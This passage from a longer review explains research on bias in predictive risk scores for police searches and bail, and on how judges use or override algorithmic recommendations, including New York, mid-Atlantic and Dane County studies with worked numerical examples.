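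All the New York evidence dates from 2008 to 2013. The nonprofit ideas42 (2021), which helped redesign the city's release assessment between 2017 and 2019, reports that a reform in force since January 2020 has greatly reduced the types of cases in which judges can set bail. Judges now decide bail for a different group of defendants, and how well they rank that group by risk is an open question.

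## Police searches and bail in New York: when a model inherits the bias of past decisions

"Bias in, bias out" is a common warning that if police officers or judges treated one group unfairly, a model trained on their records will do the same. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth examined this claim with a mathematical model of police searches. They found that it holds if an algorithm learns to predict whom officers search, but if the algorithm learns to predict what officers find, more bias against a group can lower that group's risk scores.

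### An example with 200 pedestrians

In this setup, an officer estimates the chance that a stopped pedestrian is carrying contraband, such as drugs or an illegal weapon, and searches the person if that chance is above some threshold. The officer bases the estimate on recorded facts, such as the pedestrian's age and the location, and on unrecorded ones, such as how the person behaved. A biased officer uses a lower threshold for Black pedestrians than for white ones. The data show whether a person had contraband only if the officer searched them.

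Suppose officers stop 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians whose recorded facts are otherwise the same. In each group, 20 people act very suspiciously, and 50% of them have contraband. Another 30 act slightly suspiciously, and 20% of them have it. The other 50 do nothing unusual, and 2% of them have it. In total, 17 people in each group have contraband.

Officers search white pedestrians if the chance of finding contraband is at least 40%, but Black pedestrians if it is at least 15%. They therefore search 20 white pedestrians and find contraband on 10, and search 50 Black pedestrians and find it on 16. A model's risk score for each group depends on what developers train it to predict.

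| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people searched | 50% | 32% |
| Whether officers search | 20% | 50% |
| Whether officers search and find contraband | 10% | 16% |
| Contraband, using everyone (not available in practice) | 17% | 17% |

The model trained on whether searches found contraband gives Black pedestrians the lower score. Officers searched them on weaker suspicion, which brought more innocent people into the data and lowered that group's hit rate. If officers had used a 40% threshold for both groups, both scores would have been 50%. Rambachan and Roth call this effect *bias reversal*. The more biased officers are against a group, the lower the model's risk score for that group.

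The model trained to predict searches gives Black pedestrians the higher score because officers searched more of them, a problem called *bias inheritance*. A model also inherits bias if developers treat everyone officers did not search as having no contraband, which is like recording untested patients as healthy. For the medical problem, Chang and Wiens propose an algorithm that estimates the missing diagnoses. In a test on predicting sepsis, it reduced bias without making the model worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

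The general proof of reversal follows the same reasoning as the example. For people with a given set of recorded facts, let μ be the share who have contraband. Let S be the amount by which an officer's private information raises or lowers the estimate for a particular person. The officer searches if μ + S is at least the threshold t, so the hit rate among people searched is

μ + E[S | S ≥ t − μ]

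The second term is the average of S among the people searched. Lowering the threshold adds people with smaller values of S, so this average falls. It reaches zero if officers search everyone, and the hit rate then equals the true rate μ. In the example, searching everyone would lower the score for Black people to 17%.

### Why reversal is still an error

The model can give Black pedestrians lower scores and still be unfair, because it scores everyone as if they had behaved like the people officers chose to search. In the example, both groups are equally likely to have contraband, but a rule of searching anyone with a score above 40% would search all 100 white pedestrians and no Black pedestrians. The rule would find contraband on only 17 of the 100 people searched, whereas officers found it on 10 of the 20 white pedestrians they chose to search.

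The scores for both Black and white pedestrians are too high. Because of bias, officers searched Black pedestrians less selectively than white pedestrians, which makes the scores for Black pedestrians more accurate.

In hiring, by contrast, more bias makes the model less accurate. A manager who holds Black applicants to a higher standard hires only those with strong private evidence in their favor, such as an excellent interview. A model trained on employees' performance will then overrate Black applicants in general, and the more biased the manager is, the more it will overrate them. If a manager instead hires members of a group on weaker evidence to help them, the model's predictions for that group will fall.

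The theorem compares the model with one trained on the decisions of less biased officers, so reversal also doesn't mean that the model will favor the group in absolute terms. A model could still give Black pedestrians higher scores than equally risky white pedestrians for some other reason, and the gap would have been larger if the officers had been unbiased.

For reversal to occur, officers must have useful private information. Without it, the people they searched would be no different from others with the same recorded facts, and the officers' bias would not change the model's predictions. Officers' random mistakes do not prevent reversal, as long as the mistakes are unrelated to who has contraband and meet a technical condition on how they are distributed.

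Extra searches of innocent Black pedestrians can lower the model's scores for Black pedestrians relative to white pedestrians, but removing race from the model's inputs can undo this effect. If the other inputs reveal race almost perfectly, leaving race out changes little. Otherwise, the extra searches also lower the scores of white pedestrians with similar records, and the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

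The data must also record contraband accurately. If officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore what they find on white ones, the recorded outcome is itself biased. Rambachan and Roth add that other forms of discrimination, such as stereotyping or judging members of one group less accurately, may lead to different results.

### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk program, under which police could stop and search people on the street. The records cover 2008 to 2013 and include more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only searches of Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians, for whom the result was known.

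The researchers used the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", to stand in for private information. On one part of the data, they trained a model to predict contraband from all the facts, including the stated reason. They applied it to the rest and treated people below a certain predicted risk as if officers had never searched them. They controlled how biased the simulated officers were by setting different thresholds for Black and white pedestrians. Half of the people always counted as searched, while the Black share of those searches ranged from 80% to 95%.

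The researchers then trained new models without the stated reasons and counted the Black pedestrians in the riskier half of each model's predictions. As the simulated bias increased, this number fell for the model trained on contraband among people searched. It rose for the model trained to predict searches and for the one that treated everyone who wasn't searched as having no contraband.

The simulation shows that reversal can happen with real records and limited data. But the researchers imposed the kind of bias their theory assumes, so the simulation can't show whether New York officers were biased in this way. It also can't show which group a model trained on all the actual searches would favor.

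### Bail scores for defendants with the same risk

A model can also treat groups differently because of its inputs, even if its outcome label is accurate. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) studies this in the New York bail courts, using cases from the same 2008 to 2013 period as Kleinberg and colleagues. The outcome is pretrial misconduct, meaning a released defendant misses court or is re-arrested before the case ends. A defendant's *misconduct potential* is whether this would happen if a judge released them.

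Arnold and colleagues built a conventional risk score from 12 facts about each defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record. They left out race and trained the model on the 410,479 defendants who were released, out of 567,687 cases. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, Black defendants' scores were on average 2.5 percentage points, or about 8%, higher than white defendants' scores.

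The model is linear, so this gap is the sum of each input's contribution. An input contributes the average difference in its value between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, multiplied by its weight in the model. For example, if the share with a felony conviction is 10 percentage points higher among Black defendants at equal misconduct potential, and a conviction adds 10 points to the score, this input adds one point to the gap. In the New York data, all 12 inputs differed between equally risky Black and white defendants, and nearly all the differences raised Black defendants' scores.

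Arnold and colleagues explain that biased policing and prosecution could produce such differences by giving Black defendants longer criminal records. That is plausible, but the differences can also appear when the records are unbiased. Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another have a conviction. In both groups, half of those with a conviction and a fifth of those without would commit misconduct. Risk scores of 50% for people with a conviction and 20% for people without are then exactly right in both groups. But among people who would not commit misconduct, 38% of the higher-risk group have a conviction, compared with 21% of the other. The higher-risk group therefore has a higher average score even among people with the same misconduct potential.

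So the 2.5-point gap shows unequal treatment of people who would behave the same way, but it doesn't show that biased records caused it. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that fairness has many competing definitions and that a model generally can't satisfy all of them.

To remove the gap, Arnold and colleagues adjust the inputs before fitting the model. If a felony conviction is 10 percentage points more common among Black defendants than among other defendants with the same misconduct potential, they subtract 0.1 from that input for every Black defendant. After they adjust every input this way, any linear model has a gap of zero. However, the adjustment uses race explicitly, and they warn that this could create legal liability under US discrimination law.

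### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Measuring the gap and removing it both require information about whether detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The researchers need to know the misconduct rate that would occur if judges released everyone, and how the potential for misconduct varies with race and with each input, but not what each person would have done.

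These figures could be calculated from the cases of a judge who released everyone. Because New York assigns judges quasi-randomly, this judge's defendants would be similar to other judges' defendants, and all their outcomes would be known. No real judge releases everyone, but some release 85% or more. Arnold and colleagues plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fit a curve through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if misconduct is 30% for judges who release 70% of defendants and 33% for those who release 80%, a straight line reaches 39% at full release. The researchers use the same procedure to estimate how misconduct is related to race and to each input.

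The correction made the model more accurate. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for misconduct and 0 for none), fell by about 12.5% from 0.24. If 40% of all defendants would commit misconduct, giving everyone a score of 40% would also produce an error of 0.24. When the researchers adjusted the inputs as well, the error was still 12.1% lower than in the conventional model.

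The correction alone hardly changed the racial gap, raising it from 2.5 to 2.7 points. Bias reversal is a reason to expect a bigger change. The earlier paper *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimated that judges released white defendants 4.2 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. If judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, the Black defendants they release should be safer than predicted from their files. A model trained on released defendants would then understate Black defendants' risk, and correcting this would widen the gap.

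The evidence for this is weak and depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The correction reduced the gap from 2.4 to 2.1 points with a straight line but increased it from 2.7 to 4.2 points with a quadratic curve. The main estimate is a corrected gap of 2.7 points, with a standard error of 1.0. It uses a local linear method, which fits a line mainly to the judges closest to full release.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

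Contraction stops at the release rate of the most lenient judges, but this method goes past it. Beyond that rate the data give only bounds, and a fitted curve gives a single value by assuming that the trend among observed judges continues. The trend may not continue, because the people whom even very lenient judges detain may differ from those judges disagree about.

In the 2021 paper, Arnold and colleagues tested the method on a quantity they could calculate for everyone, the misconduct rate predicted from recorded facts. They extrapolated it from released defendants and compared the result with the true average. All three curves came close, although the true average for white defendants fell just outside the local linear method's 95% confidence interval. This is encouraging, but judges may also have relied on information that the recorded facts don't capture, so detained defendants could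 still be riskier or safer than the curve implies.

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) studied the same New York judges without using a curve. From each judge's cases, they calculated worst-case bounds on the misconduct rate at full release. Since judges see similar defendants, the true rate should lie within every judge's bounds, so the researchers kept only the overlap. The table compares their bounds with the 2021 paper's estimates.

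| Misconduct rate | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Observed among those released | 26.9% | 32.9% |
| Full release, straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Full release, quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Full release, local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Full release, bounds without a curve | 28.1% to 39.2% | 32.3% to 43.5% |

The local linear estimate for Black defendants is at the top of the range that the data allow. According to the bounds, between 31% and 68% of detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so they might have been no riskier than the people judges released, or twice as risky. When Kolesár and colleagues refitted the quadratic curve with somewhat different weights on the judges, the estimates rose by three to four percentage points, to 36.2% for white defendants and 42.8% for Black defendants.

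Some conclusions hold whichever curve is used. Without assuming any curve, Kolesár and colleagues estimate that judges released white defendants 4.0 to 8.2 points more often than equally risky Black defendants. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to between 1.0 and 9.6 points, which still excludes zero. The racial gap in the conventional risk score also stays between 2.4 and 2.7 points across the curves Arnold and colleagues use. Adjusting the score's inputs using only data on released defendants reduces that gap to 0.2 points.

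The gain in accuracy is less certain. Arnold and colleagues calculated the error for the whole population from the same extrapolated figures they used to fit the corrected model. The corrected model minimizes that error by design, so it would have beaten the conventional model on this measure even if the extrapolation were wrong. An independent check would need outcomes for people judges would normally detain. Kolesár and colleagues mention a program in Kentucky that releases all defendants who meet certain conditions, and a program like that could provide these outcomes for the defendants it covers.

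### Three kinds of label

Models "trained on past decisions" can have very different problems depending on the label. If the label is the human decision, the data are complete, but the model will copy any bias that decision-makers share, as the model of New York's bail judges copied their consistent errors. Sometimes developers have little else to use because the true quality of a case is hard to measure. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give hiring, university admissions and content moderation as examples. They propose basing predictions on a rubric of relevant criteria, which leaves less room for the model to pick up biased signals. In their tests, this reduced disparities between groups and improved the quality of the people selected.

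When a model is trained on outcomes from the cases that officers or judges selected, such as contraband found in searches or misconduct by released defendants, its errors depend on how they selected those cases. These errors can favor the group that the officers or judges treated worse, so the model does not simply copy their bias. Testing the model on more cases selected in the same way won't reveal the errors, because the people searched or released in the test data will be unusual in the same ways as those in the training data.

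Developers usually want the outcome in the whole population as their label. It removes the selection problem, but researchers can rarely observe it and must estimate it by methods such as extrapolation. It can also be a poor proxy for what matters. The bail studies count re-arrest as misconduct, and re-arrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what people do. Missed court dates depend less on policing. When Arnold and colleagues used them as the only outcome, the conventional model's racial gap was 1.1 points, compared with 2.4 points when they used only re-arrest.

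Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that arrests can be a misleading proxy for crime even when no outcomes are missing. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But they are also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that includes neighborhood will give them a higher risk score. In simulated data where neighborhood had little effect on crime, leaving it out made the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime.

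## Judges who see a risk score: overrides and a randomized trial

Many American courts give the judge a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant but let the judge decide. To evaluate such a system, researchers need to know whether judges improve on the recommendations when they override them, and whether judges decide better with the score than without it.

Two studies of these questions seem to disagree. In a large mid-Atlantic city, most judges did worse than the algorithm whose recommendations they overrode. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a randomized trial found that seeing a risk score did not noticeably improve judges' decisions, and that automatically following the score's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

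### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. Under the jurisdiction's law, judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct, which means missed court dates and new arrests.

For each defendant, the judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrest leads to a recommendation to detain, which is made in about 16% of cases. The report also contains facts that the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes and which the defendant attends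 by video. The researchers could therefore read most of what the judges knew, which is unusual in studies of bail.

Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the people the algorithm recommended detaining, and they detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

A judge may override the algorithm because they disagree with it about who is risky, or because they accept its ranking but want to release more or fewer people. A judge who accepts the ranking but releases more people than the algorithm recommends will probably see more misconduct, but that doesn't mean the judge predicted risk badly.

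Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare the judge's misconduct rate with the rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but prefers a different cutoff releases the same people, so the two rates match. Any gap must come from cases where the judge ranked people differently. The New York re-ranking exercise used the same idea for judges as a group. As in the example of the 100 defendants, fixing the release rate also avoids weighing needless detentions against releases that end in misconduct.

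The comparison still requires outcomes for people whom the algorithm would release but the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues estimate these outcomes by extrapolating across judges, whose caseloads are quasi-random among people arrested at the same time and place. The New York study of racial gaps in risk scores also extrapolated across judges, but Angelova and colleagues fit a separate line for each score cutoff, using only the defendants at or below it.

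Less extrapolation is needed here than in New York because judges release most people with low scores, and at the lower cutoffs there is generally at least one judge who released all of them. The researchers estimate that 13.8% of the people the algorithm recommends releasing would commit misconduct if all were released (standard error 0.8 points), compared with 14.7% for all defendants (standard error 1.0 points).

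### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

An estimated 90% of judges had more misconduct among the people they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate, while the other 10% had less (standard error 6.1 percentage points). On average, judges' departures from the algorithm raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

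The 90% is an estimate for the judges as a group, and the data can't reliably identify which judges are in that 90%. Some judges had few cases, so their misconduct rates are noisy. The researchers used a statistical adjustment that gives less weight to noisy results, and the adjusted share is substantially higher than the share of judges whose raw misconduct rate exceeded the algorithm's. A different adjustment gave 92%. Judges' performance also persisted over time. Judges predicted from the first half of the cases to be one point worse than the algorithm were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half.

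Angelova and colleagues also report that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. Among the people judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everyone. Taken at face value, this means the people judges detained were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. This result is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm, because the 1.2-point gap is barely larger than the standard error of the extrapolated 14.7%, and the 69% has a standard error of 14.1 points. Releasing everyone would also increase total misconduct, even if it lowered the rate among those released. With 83% of defendants released, about 13 of every 100 defendants commit misconduct, compared with about 15 if all 100 were released.

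The last stretch of the fitted line is unlikely to have produced the main result. In a more cautious version of their method, the researchers extrapolate only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and use bounds for everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still do worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 7.7 points. If the researchers assume nothing about the detained defendants and ignore how cases are assigned, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could be worse.

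Omitted payoffs matter less here than in most settings because the law gives judges a single goal. Judges might still care more about violence than about missed hearings, but when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated social cost, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they split the cases by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. These checks don't cover everything a judge might care about, such as whether a defendant has young children.

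### What set the better judges apart

The better judges did not override the algorithm less often than the other judges. The two groups also didn't differ detectably in experience, sex, race, political party or whether they had a law degree. The only detectable difference in background was that judges who had worked in law enforcement were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

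That group is broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm. It includes every judge with less than a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so some of its members probably did worse. Comparisons between the groups are therefore only tentative evidence about skill.

The weaker and better judges used the algorithm's inputs, such as age and criminal record, in nearly the same way. Angelova and colleagues showed this by training a model for each group to predict its release decisions from those inputs. Following either model would have led to almost the same misconduct rate, slightly above the algorithm's. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

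In New York, a model trained to copy judges outperformed them because it left out their inconsistent reactions. The weaker judges in this study fit that pattern. They did 3.5 points worse than the algorithm, and their predictable use of its inputs explains only about 0.7 points of that gap. But a model that copied the better judges' usual decisions would lose something valuable. Whether imitation improves on a judge therefore depends on the judge, and a model trained on all the decisions together would mostly learn from the weaker majority.

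This contrast is partly circular because the researchers sorted judges by their defendants' misconduct rates and then compared the groups on those same rates. Judges who were just lucky will tend to look as though they had useful extra information. The evidence about what the judges did doesn't have this problem.

For example, the weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or had an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people when the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct.

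The researchers also found that judges' release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 points over the four shifts after they handled the case of someone accused of a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, with no detectable improvement in misconduct. The judge had usually not released that person, and the case gives almost no information about the next defendant. The rate fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and rose by 0.2 among the better ones. Each figure has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is suggestive but not firm.

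Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving less weight to race than the weaker ones did, and more to mental health, drug problems and the defendant's finances. Court records show that the better judges also set money bail less often and more often required supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol.

This last difference means that better prediction may not fully explain why these judges did better. The study treats release as a single action, but a defendant who gets treatment may behave differently from the same defendant released without it. If the conditions of release prevented some misconduct, part of these judges' advantage came from setting those conditions.

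### Randomizing whether the judge sees the score

The city's judges always had the report, so their records can't show how they would have decided without it. Dane County ran a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to produce risk scores. A separate formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without paying anything. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court showed the PSA to the judge in a randomly chosen half of first hearings.

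Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,891 first-arrest cases from this trial, about 40% of its total, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They present the results as an illustration of their method because the data are interim. They could calculate the PSA's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

| Judge's decision | Score hidden, PSA recommended signature bond | Score hidden, PSA recommended cash bail | Score shown, PSA recommended signature bond | Score shown, PSA recommended cash bail |
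|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 | 195 | 543 | 162 |
| Cash bail | 89 | 149 | 70 | 173 |

Showing judges the PSA raised their agreement score with it from 69.9% to 75.5%. The share of defendants given cash bail stayed at about 25%, so the tool changed which defendants got cash bail more than how many did.

Higher agreement doesn't show that the decisions improved. To assess whether they did, Ben-Michael and colleagues define two kinds of error using a potential outcome, which is whether a person would be arrested for a new crime if released on a signature bond. A *wrong release* is a signature bond for someone who would be arrested, and *unnecessary cash bail* is cash bail for someone who would not be. The court can count wrong releases but not unnecessary cash bail, because nobody sees how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

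Randomization lets researchers measure how much the score changed unnecessary cash bail without knowing how common it was. Because chance decided which cases came with a score, both groups have the same share of people who would not be arrested if released on a signature bond, apart from sampling error. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is a correct release, or unnecessary cash bail. If the share correctly released is higher when the judge sees the score, the share given unnecessary cash bail must be lower by the same amount.

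In symbols, let C be the share of all defendants who are correct releases, B the share who get unnecessary cash bail and W the share who are wrong releases. The subscript is 1 when the judge sees the score and 0 otherwise. Then

C₁ + B₁ = C₀ + B₀

and therefore

B₁ − B₀ = −(C₁ − C₀)

The total error rate is W + B, so showing the score changes it by

(W₁ − W₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

The court's records contain everything in the last line. One equation in the article's text omits the minus sign, but the formal theorem includes it.

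Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 750, of whom 150 are arrested and 600 are not. With the score, the judge gives them to 760, of whom 140 are arrested and 620 are not. Wrong releases fall by 10. Correct releases rise by 20, so unnecessary cash bail must fall by 20, and the score has prevented 30 errors in total.

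The total number of errors is still unknown. Without the score, 250 people got cash bail, and anywhere from 20 to 250 of them could have been harmless. The minimum is 20 because the judge with the score correctly released 20 more people. The total is therefore between 170 and 400 errors without the score and between 140 and 370 with it, and the difference is 30 whatever the true number is.

This argument holds without assuming selection on observables. The judge may use any amount of private information, because the argument compares two random groups of defendants rather than those the judge released and those the judge didn't.

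The analysis assumes that the score affects a defendant's behavior only through the judge's decision. For example, defendants might behave differently if a judge told them that a computer had rated them dangerous. The analysis also assumes that scores shown in earlier cases don't affect later ones. Using only first arrests makes this second assumption more plausible, but a judge who sees the PSA in half of all hearings might start to apply its criteria in the other half, which would make the tool's measured effect too small.

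### What showing the score changed

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in wrong releases, unnecessary cash bail or total error. The 95% confidence intervals for all three included zero, both overall and separately for men, women, white and non-white defendants. In the preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found the same when they counted missed court dates or violent crimes instead of all new crimes.

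The researchers also searched for types of cases where showing the PSA would help. The best rule they found was to show it only when the scores for missing court and new crime were fairly high and the tool had also flagged a risk of violence. Compared with never showing the PSA, this rule would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point.

The full trial had similar results. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool moved judges' decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Judges gave a signature bond to 45% of people with a new-crime score of 5 when they had the PSA and 58% when they did not. But the researchers found no significant effect on the share of defendants accused of a new crime (28% with the PSA and 27% without), or on missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or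 racial disparities.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have separated risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. Cash bail itself may also have had little effect. They estimate that the type of bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of people, who would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

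The second explanation raises a question about the trial's scoring, which counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have been arrested after release on a signature bond, even if that person pays, leaves jail and is arrested anyway. A tool could therefore reduce errors by this measure and still prevent very little crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the best decision may depend on what would happen under both options, and that their measure uses only one.

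### Why the score alone can only be bounded

The trial had no group in which the PSA's recommendation automatically became the decision, so researchers have to infer how well those recommendations would perform from cases that a judge decided. As in the earlier bail example, only the cases where the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation affect the comparison.

In the group whose judge did not see the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the records show whether they were arrested. The judge also set cash bail for 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows whether those people would have been arrested if they had been given one.

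Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the 195 were arrested for a new crime and 135 were not. Any number of the unseen 89, from none to all, could have been harmless.

| Errors under the PSA alone, compared with the judge | If all 89 were harmless | If none were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary cash bail | 46 more | 135 more |
| Wrong releases | 60 fewer | 29 more |
| Total errors | 14 fewer | 164 more |

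With these numbers, the PSA would certainly set more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, but it might make more or fewer errors overall.

The other half of the trial narrows the range. Judges who saw the PSA gave signature bonds to 89% of the people it recommended for them, compared with 85% when they did not see it. Since the two groups are alike, the outcomes of the additional people released also help to show how people in the first half whose outcomes were not observed would have behaved. Contraction uses differences between strict and lenient judges in the same way, but here the county created the difference by random assignment.

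The real results resemble the example. Following the PSA automatically would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judges set, overall and among men and non-white defendants. The differences in wrong releases were generally not significant. Among non-white defendants, the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher than that of judges working without the score.

Whether the judges were better overall depends on how bad unnecessary cash bail is compared with a wrong release. In the example, if all 89 people were harmless, the PSA would set 46 more cases of unnecessary cash bail and make 60 fewer wrong releases. The judge would then be better only if unnecessary cash bail were more than about 1.3 times (60/46) as bad as a wrong release. Ben-Michael and colleagues did the equivalent calculation with the real data, allowing for sampling error. They could conclude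 that the judges were better only when they counted unnecessary cash bail as at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release. They tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly better.

So when the two errors count equally, the comparison for new crime is inconclusive. The article's broader claim that the PSA alone is less accurate than judges is well supported for unnecessary cash bail but too strong for total error.

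The preprint gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The second threshold is lower partly because violent crime is rare, so it is weaker evidence for the judges than it looks. Only 5% of defendants had a recorded violent offense, so on this measure nearly everyone who gets cash bail gets it unnecessarily, and a harsher rule will look bad. Many people would also say that a violent crime is far more than three times as bad as needless cash bail. They would then set the weight below 0.35, where the data are inconclusive.

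The same method works for any rule that researchers can apply to the old case files. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release as a Dane County judge would. In every subgroup, Llama 3 imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judges did, and how often it wrongly released defendants generally did not differ significantly from the judges' record.

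This was a test of one fairly old model with one prompt. The prompt included instructions to weigh unnecessary jail against the risks of missed court dates and crime, but not how many people a Dane County judge usually releases. The model may have ranked defendants badly, or it may have ranked them reasonably well and set too low a risk threshold for cash bail. The result doesn't show which happened, and it is weak evidence about newer models.

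### How both results can be true

The two studies share only one comparison, between judges who can see a score and the score alone. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm did better. In Dane County, following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the decisions of judges who saw its recommendations, and for most weights the comparison favored the judges or was unclear.

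The studies differ most in how they treated the algorithm's cutoff. Angelova and colleagues adjusted it to match each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unchanged, which were for cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still make more errors if its cutoff is too strict.

Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would offend. A judge sets cash bail for 25 people, of whom 15 would offend, so the judge makes 20 errors: 10 unnecessary bails and 10 wrong releases. If an algorithm sets cash bail for the 25 people it ranks as highest risk, and 17 of them would offend, it makes 16 errors. If its recommendation rule instead sets cash bail for the top 36, and 19 of them would offend, it makes 23 errors: 17 unnecessary bails and 6 wrong releases. The first study's method, which compares the two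 at the judge's bail rate, would favor the algorithm. The second study's method, which uses the algorithm's recommendations, would favor the judge, even though the algorithm ranks the defendants the same way in both cases.

Both approaches are valid. A county deciding whether to automatically follow the PSA needs to know how its actual recommendations would perform, while one that could change the cutoff needs to know whether the PSA ranks defendants accurately by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method could evaluate a version of the PSA that set cash bail for only 25% of defendants, which would make the studies easier to compare.

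The cutoff may not explain everything, because the tools also differed. The mid-Atlantic city built its algorithm from local data and updated it several times. When Angelova and colleagues replaced it with boosted decision trees like those used in New York, misconduct fell by only another 0.4 points, so the simple tool was already predicting almost as well as its inputs allowed. The PSA is a national tool, and Griffin and colleagues suspect that it predicted poorly in Dane County.

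The judges may also have had different information. In the city, judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to anyone, and the prosecutor was almost never at the hearing. In Dane County, prosecuting and defense lawyers took part in the hearings and may have told the judge useful things that the PSA lacked. Neither study tests this explanation.

The two studies also classified decisions differently. The city study counted defendants who paid bail as released, while the Dane County study counted everyone given cash bail as bailed, whether or not they paid and went home. The city study fixed the release rate so that it didn't have to weight each type of error, while the Dane County result changes with the weight.

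### Recommendations become part of the record

Both sets of judges responded to what they read. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. The higher risk score and the changed recommendation may each explain part of that drop.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a policy change in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a risk prediction. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for people at low or moderate risk, but didn't change how risk was calculated.

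Albright compared changes in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with changes for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. After the policy began, decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright also compared people just below and just above the cutoff for high risk, before and after the change, and found that these decisions rose by around 40% for those just below it.

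The policy also required judges to consider the predicted risk, which some may have ignored before, so these figures could overstate the effect of the recommendation. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people near the cutoff. It also raised them by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanors who had no recorded risk factors, even though judges would have learned little from the risk level in those cases.

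Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge, because if someone released on official advice commits a crime, the people who designed the policy share the blame. The results fit this account better than the idea that judges learned something new about risk, but they don't prove it. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought the state wanted them to. Either way, the finding further weakens the reply that Kleinberg and colleagues based on the Philadelphia guidelines.

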